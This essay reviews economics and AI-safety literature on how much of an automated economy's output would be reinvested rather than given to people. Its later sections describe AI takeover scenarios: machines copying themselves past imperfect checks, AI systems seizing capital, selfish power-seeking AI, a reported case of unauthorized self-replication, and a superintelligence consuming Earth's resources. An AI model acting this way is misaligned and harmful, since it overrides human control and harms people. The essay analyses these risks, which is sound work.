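The problem is worse without a deadline, because switching to goods for people later always gives them more, so no date is best. A modest preference for earlier goods doesn't help if goods otherwise count equally. Even if the controller discounted goods by 3% for each year of delay, it would keep waiting, because each year multiplies the flow of goods by 2.2. As long as V stayed above the discount rate, the controller would never switch, and people would get nothing from an economy meant to supply them.

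This matters in practice because space offers room to keep expanding after the Earth is full. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated how long it would take to dismantle the planet Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the power would be used to launch material into space, and half of that material would become new collectors. Each batch of collectors would take five years to make and put in place, and would then power more digging to supply material for further collectors.

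The robots would take 31 years to dismantle Mercury and would remove most of it in the last four, so anyone waiting for the project to pay off would have seen little sign of it after 27 years. Building could continue even after the swarm was complete. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to use the swarm's power to launch probes to other galaxies, where the probes would copy themselves and start building again.

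The controller could also provide for people while it builds. Suppose it gave them 1% of net output from the start and reinvested 99%. With V at 0.8, the economy would be only 8% smaller after ten years than if it had reinvested everything. The 1% would exceed the economy's entire starting output within six years. People would need a larger allowance until then, but afterwards they could become far richer without the controller ever switching from building to consuming. The argument for building first therefore strongly supports reinvesting a very high share of output, but it gives much less reason to go from 99% to 100%.

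### What would stop growth

On Earth, growth would reach its limits sooner than most of these calculations assume. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose in line with capital, the 1,097-fold growth in the ten-year plan would need 22,000 terawatts. If that power came from nuclear reactors, their heat would warm the planet by about 11°C, before counting changes in cloud or ice. Solar panels would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they would have to cover much of its surface, including the oceans.

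Growth of that size would take about nine years at a V of 0.8 and 17.5 years at 0.4. More efficient machines would allow more growth from the same energy, but shortages of copper or land might end it earlier. Forethought expects better technology to shorten the doubling time as well, and it roughly estimates that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before it reached the limit the Earth can support. Even at six weeks per doubling, the rate at which rats multiply in good conditions, the same growth would take just over a year.

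These limits make building first more attractive for a controller confined to the Earth. Once there is no room for more machines, reinvestment achieves nothing and all net output is free for other uses. People would wait a decade or two at most, if the controller then gave them the output.

The wait could be far longer if the economy expanded beyond the Earth. The Sun gives off about 3 billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs. An economy that used all the Earth's sunlight would need another 27 years to use all the Sun's output at a V of 0.8, or 55 years at 0.4.

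Geometry would eventually slow the factories' growth. For the lunar factory, Freitas and Gilbreath report an argument that units packed together on a flat surface soon surround one another. Only those at the edge can then add neighbours, so growth stops being exponential unless the inner units can send materials outwards. About 3 billion seed factories would cover the Moon, and cooperating factories would reach that number in roughly 22 working years.

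An economy spreading between the stars would have a similar problem in three dimensions. It can't expand faster than light, so the volume within its reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is about 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a millennium. Even a very patient controller that discounted future goods by only 0.1% a year would switch from building to consuming after about 3,000 years.

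## When people choose how much to consume

The plan of building first and consuming later is based on valuing every loaf equally, which people don't do. If they controlled an automated economy, they would probably keep a large part of its output for themselves from the start. They could do so as owners of the machines, as voters, or through an AI that faithfully carried out their wishes.

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) describes a simple version of such an AI. It runs an economy with no human workers and tries to maximise what people consume, weighting each good by its market price. People's purchases therefore influence what it produces, though rich buyers have more influence than poor ones. The model covers a single moment, so it can be used to work out how many loaves and shoes to make, but not how many to give up this year for a larger economy next year. Frank Ramsey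 studied that choice in 1928.

### Ramsey's rule

Ramsey asked how a community should divide its income each year between consumption and saving to get the greatest total benefit over time. In an automated economy, the answer depends on the return on new machines, V, and on two facts about people. The discount rate, ρ, is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, one more loaf becomes worth half as much to them if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

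With V at 0.8, a unit of output turned into machines grows to 2.2 units in a year. Suppose people already expect to consume twice as much next year as they do now. If η is 1, each unit next year will be worth half a unit today, so the 2.2 units will be worth 1.1 and people should save more. If η is 2, the 2.2 units will be worth only 0.56, and people should consume more now. On the best path neither change would help, because the return on machines exactly offsets people's impatience and the falling value of extra goods. In symbols, V = ρ + η × growth rate, which gives

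growth rate = (V − ρ) / η

reinvested share = growth rate / V

With V at 0.8 and ρ at 0.02, the results are:

| η | Growth rate per year | Reinvested share | Doubling time | Time until people consume as much as the whole starting net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 98% | 11 months | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 65% | 16 months | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 0.39 | 49% | 21 months | 1.7 years |

If η were below about 0.98, the formula would give an impossible share of more than 100%. The community would then always do better by waiting longer, so the switch would never come.

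If people learned that machines would soon copy themselves twice as fast, each unit they saved would earn more, which would encourage saving, but they would also be richer later whatever they did now, which would discourage it. The two effects cancel when η is 1. Above 1, the second is stronger, so people consume more today. For the same reason, the reinvested share cannot exceed 1/η, however high V becomes. With η at 2, doubling V from 0.8 to 1.6 doubles the growth rate but leaves the share at about 49%.

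The last column of the table shows a weakness of the formula. Americans now consume more than nine-tenths of net output. With η at 1, the formula would cut that share to 2.5% at first, and people would wait almost five years for their consumption to return to its current level. Voters would almost certainly reject this. The formula also has no minimum for food or medicine, which a realistic plan would need.

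### The evidence on η

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts η between about 1 and 2 for this kind of choice. It cites a 2006 study in which the economist Raj Chetty inferred η from how people's working hours respond to pay. Higher wages don't make people work much less, as they would if extra consumption lost value very quickly. Chetty estimated η at about 1 and argued that values above 2 are hard to justify. The series also cites a 2018 survey in which Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 economists what value to use in Ramsey's formula. The most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35, which would mean reinvesting 72% of net output.

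Studies of how saving responds to interest rates give somewhat higher values of η. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a review of 2,735 estimates, in which the American average implies an η of about 1.7. The model uses 1.5, partly because the review also found that households in richer countries are more willing to postpone consumption. In the review, a doubling of income is associated with a fall in η from about 1.7 to 1.4. If that pattern continued, three doublings would bring η close to 1 and the reinvested share close to 100%. That is a large extrapolation from a comparison between countries, and nearly all the evidence comes from economies where savings earn a few per cent a year, not 80%.

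The evidence therefore suggests that the economy would reinvest somewhere between half and nearly all of its net output. Even half would be about eight times the share the United States reinvests today.

### Danger and the discount rate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies Ramsey's formula to its own estimates of V to show how much consumption could slow growth. Its estimate of V is 0.59 after allowing for construction delays and costlier mining. The formula lowers growth to 0.32 a year, so output would double in 2.2 years instead of 14 months. For plants that run every hour of the week, growth falls from 0.95 to 0.57 a year. These results match an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 0.1.

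A ρ of 0.1 is high by the usual standards (*GATE* uses 0.03 to 0.07), but the world might not be stable during rapid AI-driven growth. If a catastrophe had a one-in-ten chance each year of killing everyone, goods promised for ten years' time would have about a 35% chance of reaching anybody, so people would have good reason to consume more now. In this example, raising ρ from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers the reinvested share from 64% to 55%.

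Some dangers could instead be a reason to save more beforehand, such as a war that would destroy factories but spare most people. If fast growth made a catastrophe more likely, the community might want to slow growth or spend more on safety, but the formula doesn't account for either response.

Binder puts little trust in the formula, mainly because it describes a single planner choosing for an isolated economy. Firms, countries and individuals compete, and those that reinvest more soon outgrow the rest. Binder therefore thinks a reinvested share of one half is on the low side.

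### Could people save too little for rapid growth?

Growth would be rapid even if η were well above 1. With V at 0.8 and ρ at 0.02, η would have to be 39 to keep growth down to 2% a year, and no estimate of η is near that high.

Trammell and Korinek consider a more general case in which technology also keeps improving, so V rises over time. They find that the share people save may go up or down as interest rates rise, but as long as η has an upper limit, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Saving could fall that fast only if η rose quickly and without limit as people got richer. Across countries in *GATE*, η is instead lower where people are richer.

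Automation could also change saving without changing anyone's preferences, by moving income from one group to another. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mostly on wages currently save less than people who live mostly on capital, so a shift from wages to profits would raise saving. But they also cite models in which most of the capital is held by retired people, who have less reason to wait and would spend more of it.

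### Who pays for the machines

Before automation is complete, some of the money for new machines may have to come from the savings of the workers they replace. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when this dependence ends. It defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of physical capital and artificial labour can pay for all the investment that continued automation requires.

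For example, suppose this investment takes 25% of output and owners save 40% of their income. If capital and AI earn half of all income, owners save 20% of output, and workers must supply the other 5%. If capital and AI earn 70%, owners save 28%, enough to fund the investment without workers' savings.

Breakaway is a financial condition, so an economy could reach it while people still did some of the work, or could automate almost everything and still need workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman show that further automation can bring breakaway closer while reducing output, because it moves income from workers to the owners of AI. Adding artificial labour always increases the owners' saving, but it lowers total wages only if AI is a close enough substitute for people. In their model, if physical capital earns a third of income, the elasticity of substitution between AI and people must be above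 3 for total wages to fall. Investors might also stop relying on workers' savings while these were still useful, because they expected wages to fall.

The opposite can happen if most saving comes from wages. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation makes wages collapse. People then save less, the capital stock shrinks, and later generations are poorer, although people who already own capital benefit.

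Both results follow from assumptions about who saves. Edhan and Hellman set the saving rates in advance, so their model can't predict how much owners would choose to reinvest. If owners spent everything they earned, breakaway would never happen. Under full automation, there would be hardly any wages to save from, so the reinvested share would depend almost entirely on whoever owned or taxed the machines.

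### Whose preferences count

Ownership today is very unequal. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that 42% of Americans own no stocks. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything. An average η for the whole population might therefore be a poor guide to how much an automated economy would reinvest.

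Over time, the most patient owners would hold a growing share of the capital. Suppose that 1% of the capital belongs to people who reinvest 90% of their income and the other 99% to people who reinvest half. With V at 0.8, the first group's capital grows at 0.72 a year and the second's at 0.40. After 14 years the two groups own equal amounts, and the economy as a whole reinvests 70%. Ten years after that it reinvests 88%, because the first group owns nearly all the capital, though neither group has changed the share of income it reinvests. Trammell argues that this process has been weak in the past because extra capital lowered interest rates and raised wages, effects that would disappear once machines could replace workers.

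People who expected this would have a further reason to save if their wealth determined how much AI labour they would later control, as *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes. Ramsey's planner, who chooses for the whole community, has no such motive, because households can't all get ahead of one another.

A small group of owners might also accept more danger than most people would. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a few people who are exceptionally willing to take risks could decide to deploy transformative AI. How much risk is worth taking depends heavily on η. If η is 2, the first doubling of consumption brings half the benefit that unlimited wealth could bring, so it makes little sense to risk one's life for more. If η is 1 or less, the possible benefit has no ceiling, and a large enough fortune could justify almost any risk.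 The paper also warns that a single value of η may not describe both how people save and how they feel about the end of humanity.

Voters could change the outcome by taxing capital. If owners have an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.02, and the government takes 10% of the value of all capital each year and gives it to people who spend it, growth falls from 0.52 to 0.45 a year. Total consumption starts 24% higher than without the tax but falls behind after about three years. People who own no machines, however, would have had no income without the tax. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds a similar conflict between growth and sharing, because the more an economy saves, the more capable its AI must be to finance a universal basic income.

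Trammell also discusses a minimum spending rate. American charitable foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but an owner who earned 80% a year on assets and spent 5% of them would still reinvest 94% of the income. The minimum would have to be 40% of assets a year to limit reinvestment to half of income.

Such measures would be hard to enforce in one country, because companies could put robot factories almost anywhere. Some countries might also have few domestic owners left to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like Britain that pays foreign companies for AI. In the cautious version, these payments stay at about an eighth of output, and foreigners come to own around 70% of the country's capital. If the payments grow as automation spreads, foreigners end up owning almost all of it. The country's voters could still tax activity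 within its borders, but people elsewhere would decide how much of the profit to reinvest.

### Human owners and AI owners

Some of the owners might be AI systems. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers a "dual" economy in which AI systems control their own earnings and accumulate capital alongside people. Companies might hand over this control, for instance to gain market share, or the AI systems might take it.

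People could do well in such an economy even as their share of it shrank. Suppose humans and AI each start with half the capital, and humans consume half their income while the AI reinvests everything. With V at 0.8, humans own less than 2% of the capital after ten years, but they consume 55 times as much as at the start. Growiec and colleagues are less optimistic. In their version, the human economy still relies on human thinking, with AI as a tool at most, so it barely grows, and the AI economy captures all the gains from faster growth.

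Either way, people would keep their capital only as long as the AI respected their property. Growiec and colleagues warn that the two economies might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. A sufficiently capable AI could then seize all the capital and leave people with whatever income it chose, possibly none. Their survey of policies assumes this doesn't happen.

One policy they favour is universal basic capital, which would give everyone an equal claim on the income from machines. Payments would rise automatically as the capital stock grew, whereas a fixed basic income would soon become trivial by comparison. People could not sell or accumulate these claims, because otherwise the most patient would end up with most of them again. If a public fund held the capital for everyone, its rule for how much to pay out would largely determine s.

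### If people had enough

Ramsey's formula assumes that people always want more, but they might eventually have everything they want, although this would take some time. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If half of output were reinvested, total output would have to grow about twentyfold, which would take seven or eight years at a growth rate of 0.4 a year.

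Wants could also grow with production. In an interview on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, Trammell said that new goods can keep extra consumption valuable, and can even make richer people less willing to give up consumption for safety. Someone in 1900 with unlimited money would soon have had no use for more horses and carriages, but could not have bought antibiotics or a flight to Australia.

People also want things that factories cannot make more of. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automated goods become cheap while the supply of something else, such as well-placed land, stays fixed. If people tire quickly of the automated goods, they spend less on them in total as prices fall, and use the money to bid up the price of land. Many people would then still feel that they lacked something that more machines could not provide.

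Suppose people did reach a limit. A planner who cared only about their consumption would build until the economy could supply that much, then stop reinvesting except for repairs. At a growth rate of 0.4 a year, the economy would reach even a limit a thousand times the starting level in about 17 years.

With private owners, the same limit could push the reinvested share towards one. Income that an owner doesn't want to spend will probably stay invested unless the owner gives it away or a government taxes it. An owner who earned $1 billion a year from machines and wanted to buy only $50 million worth of things would reinvest 95% just by leaving the rest in the business.

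## When competition sets the share

On one view, it would matter little if a planner, an electorate or an owner preferred to consume half of an automated economy's output, because whoever reinvests more soon controls most of the economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two countries of equal size, each with a V of 0.8. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. The first produces about twice as much as the second after two years, and 55 times as much after ten. By then, the two together reinvest 99% of their net output.

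The disadvantage depends heavily on how much a country keeps for its people:

| Reinvested share | Size of a rival that reinvests everything, after two years (own size = 1) | After ten years | Time until the rival is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.2 | 55 | 21 months |
| 80% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8.7 years |
| 99% | 1.02 | 1.08 | 87 years |

Competition therefore puts a country at a severe disadvantage if it consumes half of its output, but at almost none if it consumes 1%. A fixed allowance would also slow the country's growth less than a fixed share. If people received half of the starting net output every year, and no more as the economy grew, the rival's economy would end up about twice as large and stay at that ratio.

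Starting late can set a country back more than consuming a modest share of its output. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A country that reinvested 90% would take 17 years to fall that far behind a rival that reinvested everything.

In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman made a similar argument about settling space. He imagined "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with worthwhile lives, competing with "Locusts", who only want to expand as fast as possible. He expected the Eudaimonians to be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed first and use what they had claimed for good lives later. If so, competition would delay goods for people more than it reduced them, provided the race eventually ended.

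### What a larger rival could do

A much larger neighbour does no harm in itself. Luxembourg is tiny beside Germany and France, and its people are richer than Germans or the French. In the two-country example, people in the country that reinvests half still get richer as their economy grows. They suffer only if the larger country uses its size against them, by attacking, by outbidding them for scarce ore and land, or by claiming territory that nobody yet owns.

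Binder describes a military danger. A country with automated industry could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon and would need few soldiers to use them. But a country that reinvested everything would have no new weapons. Suppose its rival reinvested 90% and spent the other 10% on arms. After two years, the country that reinvested everything would be 17% larger, but the rival would have new weapons worth more than a third of its original capital stock. A country that knew when war would come could build factories until 15 months beforehand and then switch to weapons, by the same 1/V rule that applies to consumer goods. Since nobody knows the date, military competition would probably push s well above one half but keep it below one, and neither the reinvested output nor the weapons would reach people as goods.

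### Machines that copy themselves first

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes how machines could absorb all output even though no person, company or government wants them to. The model economy has hardware, consumer goods and electricity, which is fixed at one unit. Hardware lasts for one generation. Each machine runs software that determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts producing consumer goods, and every copy inherits that software. Companies own the machines and decide how much electricity each one gets, so the companies can always switch a machine off.

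For example, suppose that H units of hardware, sharing the one unit of electricity, produce 4H/(1+H) units of output each generation:

| Hardware | Output | Needed to replace hardware | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

One unit of hardware is best for people. A second unit would add 0.67 to output but cost 1 to replace. With three units, each gets a third of the electricity, which is just enough for it to make its own replacement. (The formula relaxes one of the paper's technical conditions, under which the first sliver of hardware would raise output at an unlimited rate. Here the rate is 4.)

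The economy with three units uses all of its output to replace worn-out hardware, so it has no net output and does not grow. This is worse than reinvesting everything, which at least leads to a larger economy.

Ely and Szentes ask which of these economies would last. They find prices at which supply equals demand in every market, then imagine that a copying error slightly changes the software in a few machines. The economy is evolutionarily stable if the altered machines can't multiply faster than the standard ones. Which economies are stable depends on what buyers know about the software.

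If buyers can tell exactly what each machine will do, the efficient economy can be stable. In the example, a standard machine costs 1, and so does a full supply of electricity for it. An altered machine that makes 1.1 copies before any consumer goods would have 0.9 units of goods to sell. If nobody will pay for its copies, its owner would lose 0.1 by running it, and so leaves it off. Ely and Szentes prove that prices at which altered copies are worth nothing can exist, but they don't prove that a market must reach them. If altered machines sold for the same price as standard ones, owners would have no reason to switch them off, and the altered machines would spread.

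If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. The variant that makes 1.1 copies per generation then grows about 117-fold relative to the rest in 50 generations. If it starts as one machine in 10,000, it outnumbers the standard type after 97 generations. More and more machines share the electricity until there are three units of hardware and nothing is left for people. That economy is stable because each machine has only enough electricity to make one copy, whatever its software.

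In the most realistic case, which lies between these two, buyers see an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine's maker produced. Ely and Szentes prove that only the economy that makes nothing for people is stable, however small the errors in these readings are.

Suppose that readings of how many copies a machine makes can be wrong by up to 0.1, and that large errors are rarer than small ones. A standard machine, which makes one copy, then never gives a reading above 1.1. If buyers scrapped every copy with a higher reading, a variant that makes 1.1 copies would lose half of them and die out. But a variant that makes 1.01 copies would exceed the limit only once in 200 times, so it would still multiply by 1.005 in each generation. Halving the deviation halves the variant's advantage but cuts its chance of being caught by three-quarters, so a variant with a small enough deviation always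 outgrows the standard machine.

### How much the theorem depends on its assumptions

The theorem covers only the very long run. With readings accurate to within 0.1 and the strictest scrapping, even the fastest-spreading variant would take about 140 generations to double its numbers relative to the standard machines. With readings ten times as accurate, it would take about 14,000 generations. A generation of industrial equipment might last a year or more, so people would have plenty of time to notice and respond. Less thorough scrapping would let variants spread faster.

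The proof also requires errors to become steadily rarer as they get larger, up to the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally common, buyers would catch the 1.01 variant 5% of the time, and the variant would shrink.

Buyers in the model judge each machine from a single reading. A manufacturer or regulator could instead average the readings from 400 machines running the same software. This would typically measure their copying rate to within 0.002 and expose the 1.01 variant. The model includes no regulator, and it assumes that people can neither rewrite the software nor predict its behaviour from the code.

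They could still catch a simple copying error without understanding the code, though, by comparing each new machine's software with an approved master copy and rejecting any that differed. This would not work if every generation of AI designed or trained the next, because the new software would be different on purpose. Ely and Szentes have in mind robots that build robots as well as this case, where their argument is most convincing.

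Excess copying becomes a loss for people because Ely and Szentes assume that the supply of electricity is fixed. If power plants multiplied along with other machines, the variants could spread without taking electricity from other uses, and the standard machines would keep making as many consumer goods as before. Ely and Szentes justify the assumption by pointing to limits on natural resources. An economy doubling every year might reach the Earth's energy limits in about a decade, so the assumption could fit a mature automated economy better than a young one.

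The economist Tyler Cowen suggested other changes to the model in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. If costs rose with scale, it would be harder for machines that only copy themselves to take over. They might also spread at the expense of other machines instead of people. Third, Cowen suggested offering the machines better contracts, since in the model people can only destroy a deviant machine if they detect it. A contract could influence an AI that had something to gain or lose, but not the machines in the model, which always make the same number of copies.

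### The production web

Companies could drift in the same direction without any copying errors. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story that begins with software for managing staff and finances. Companies that use it outperform those that don't, so nearly all adopt it. Largely automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, and robots and software replace their remaining workers. The companies form a "production web" that can run without any outside supplier.

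For some time, people receive plentiful, cheap goods. The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them satisfied, and cheap goods make it hard to show in court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Machines then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

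Critch tells the story three ways, all with the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch concludes that fixing any single company or AI system would not be enough, and that the pressure to produce more would also have to fall.

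The stories don't fully explain why companies would stop serving their owners. An automated manager that was loyal to shareholders could invest as heavily as any rival and still pay them later. Perhaps boards would gradually give up control, each letting its software act without consultation because meetings slowed it down. Every board might want the others to stop, but the first to stop would fall behind. This could explain why companies invested too much and drifted away from their owners' wishes. It explains the loss of farmland and water less well, because a manager with any loyalty left would protect them, and keeping people alive would take a tiny share of output.

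### Companies without owners

Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that competition would remove the owners too. In the paper's thought experiment, superintelligent software runs companies and governments hardly interfere with markets. Companies grow mainly by reinvesting what remains of their output after wages, wear, taxes and payments to owners and lenders. The companies that kept these payments lowest would grow fastest. Wages would fall to the minimum needed for survival, or to zero if machines were cheaper than people. Companies that paid households a profit would lose out to companies that belonged to other companies or to nobody.

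Companies would then sell mostly to other companies that were investing. Pueyo writes that such an economy would serve no purpose and would result only from selection for growth. Wealth would not protect people, since senior managers and owners would be as unnecessary as everyone else. Pueyo compares people who lived on the profits to parasites on systems more capable than themselves. Parasites in nature survive by reproducing quickly, which people could not do.

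The thought experiment gives no growth rates, and how seriously to take it depends on them. With V at 0.8, a company that paid 5% of its net output to its owners would take 17 years to fall to half the size of an equally efficient company that paid nothing. If it were 10% more productive than its rival, it could pay out 9% and keep up. Ordinary differences in efficiency could therefore outweigh modest payments to people for a long time. The thought experiment also requires somebody to set up a company without owners, which a government could outlaw. Pueyo doubts governments would keep enough power over global markets to do so.

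Pueyo has a more persuasive answer to the idea that even a tiny share of a vast economy would make everyone rich. If machines and people competed for the same land and energy, food prices could rise along with the economy, and a small share of total income might then buy very little.

Pueyo would change what makes companies grow. For instance, customers and governments could favour companies that published good results on wages and resource use, so that serving people helped a company expand.

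### Breeding or natural selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some types leave more copies than others, and that copies resemble their originals. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. He expects companies and governments under pressure from rivals to adopt the most effective systems and hand them more and more decisions, and he thinks these systems would tend to be deceptive and seek power.

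The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. People decide which dogs reproduce, and they have bred many kinds to be gentle and obedient. Competition between companies can work similarly. Flying became safer while airlines competed for customers, because passengers and regulators punished airlines that had accidents. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

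Their reply is a good answer to the fear that selfish machines would take over a market against everyone's wishes, but it does not help with the two-country example, in which the breeders themselves want growth. A government that feared its neighbours would choose machines that expanded industry quickly, and perfectly obedient machines would expand it as instructed. Boudry and Friederich make a related point about military AI, which people could breed to be lethal just as they have bred dogs to fight.

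*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them. Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) warns that even breeding could go wrong, because people would have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, choosing animals by visible traits long before anyone understood genetics.

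This is true, but Ely and Szentes' model shows why the comparison might fail. Buyers in the model also judge machines by outward behaviour, and they catch large deviations much more easily than small ones. An owner soon notices that a dog bites, but people may not notice that a factory system is making 1% too many copies of itself.

Müller and colleagues also report that AI systems have already copied themselves onto other computers without permission by exploiting security weaknesses. Such copying could give a program more computing power, but it would change the division of output only if the copies also controlled factories. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves. Such a ban would need a clear test of which systems it covered. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that before regulators can control an AI system's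 reproduction, they need a measurable way to decide when the system can evolve.

### One controller or several

A single controller with no rivals could choose any value of s without being outgrown. Its choice would depend on its aims, which might or might not include goods for people. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligence would leave its development to blind selection when it could plan it instead. Machines that made too many copies could still spread inside its economy, but it would probably understand their software far better than human buyers could. This would put it close to the case where Ely and Szentes find that an efficient economy can last.

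The controller would also have to prevent new rivals from growing. Suppose a hidden competitor started at a thousandth of the controller's size and reinvested everything. It would catch up in 17 years if the controller reinvested half of its output, and in 86 years if the controller reinvested 90%. The competitor would need mines and power plants, which are hard to hide, and even if the controller reinvested only half, the competitor would still be about 5% of its size after ten years. A watchful controller could therefore consume a large share of its output.

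Several controllers would have a strong reason to agree to limit reinvestment. If they all reinvested half their output instead of all of it, their relative sizes would be the same, but their people would receive goods from the start. Each would still do better by secretly reinvesting more than the rest.

Binder doubts that countries could agree to forgo automation. If one country banned the robots, others would still build the factories. Even if the United States and China both abstained, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to automate would be permanent.

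A limit on growth might be easier to maintain than a ban, because every country could still become much richer while obeying it. Small violations would bring little advantage. A country that reinvested 55% instead of the agreed 50% would take 17 years to build an economy twice as large as the others'. A country that abandoned the limit entirely would have an economy 22% larger than the others' after six months, but its new mines and power plants would be visible from space. The other countries would have time to respond, but only if they had already agreed on what to do.

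The agreement would have to limit growth, not just the reinvested share. A country that raised its V from 0.8 to 1.6 by inventing better machines could reinvest half its output and still grow as fast as one that reinvested everything with a V of 0.8. Inspectors would find it harder to detect a better design than a new mine. They would also have to decide which data centres counted as part of industry.

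Controllers might also cooperate in ways that didn't benefit people. Pueyo expects automated companies could coordinate on shared problems, such as a shortage of resources, without giving up any resources for human use. Companies that agreed to build fewer mines could use the steel they saved to build their own computers.

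## When a superintelligence has aims of its own

A controller with no rivals could still leave people with nothing, even if it didn't dislike them. If their food, land and electricity could help it get something else it wanted, everything it used for people would be a loss by its own standards.

### Why so many aims call for more factories

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. It called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

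The philosopher Nick Bostrom made two related claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system might have no goal that people would recognise as worthwhile. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because energy, materials and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

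Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it ran an automated economy and had ten years to make as many as it could, the 1/V rule would apply to it too, and it would make no paperclips until the last 15 months.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the idea mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions and gives an agent a score for the final state of each one. The agent picks the plan with the highest total score. If a region's score is the same whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to that region.

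A superintelligence's indifference to a region does not protect that region. Suppose the controller cares only about what it builds on the Moon, and solar panels in a farming district would take 10 units of energy to build and later return 100. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a project that gives back what it uses a "cheap lunch", and they prove that adding one in a region the agent doesn't care about never lowers its total score. If the extra 90 units could improve anything on the Moon, the score rises. The controller would spare the farms only if their condition affected its score.

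The agent in this model knows the result of every action, meets no resistance and values only the final outcome. Most people also care how they get what they want, and wouldn't kill a neighbour for a larger garden even if they were sure of getting away with it.

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence predicts much about real systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent seeking it. Agents have many goals and may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one. Predicting a catastrophe would also require showing that an AI cared so little about the consequences that it would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires, and found that they would lean towards choices that leave less to chance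 and towards keeping their current desires.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For instance, whether a general is more powerful than a newspaper owner depends on what each wants to do. But Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A superintelligence that already ran the world's industry would be such an agent.

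### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* predicts that an AI would most likely use up the Earth for its own ends and wipe out humanity in the process. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim complete certainty, and they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

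In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have a great many strange preferences. If even one had no limit, the AI would have a use for all the resources left after it had met the others. Human preferences can be mixed in the same way. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface but won't stockpile oxygen afterwards. The same diver may also always want to make the world a little better, and so never be fully satisfied. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use more and more resources to check the colour and guard the car.

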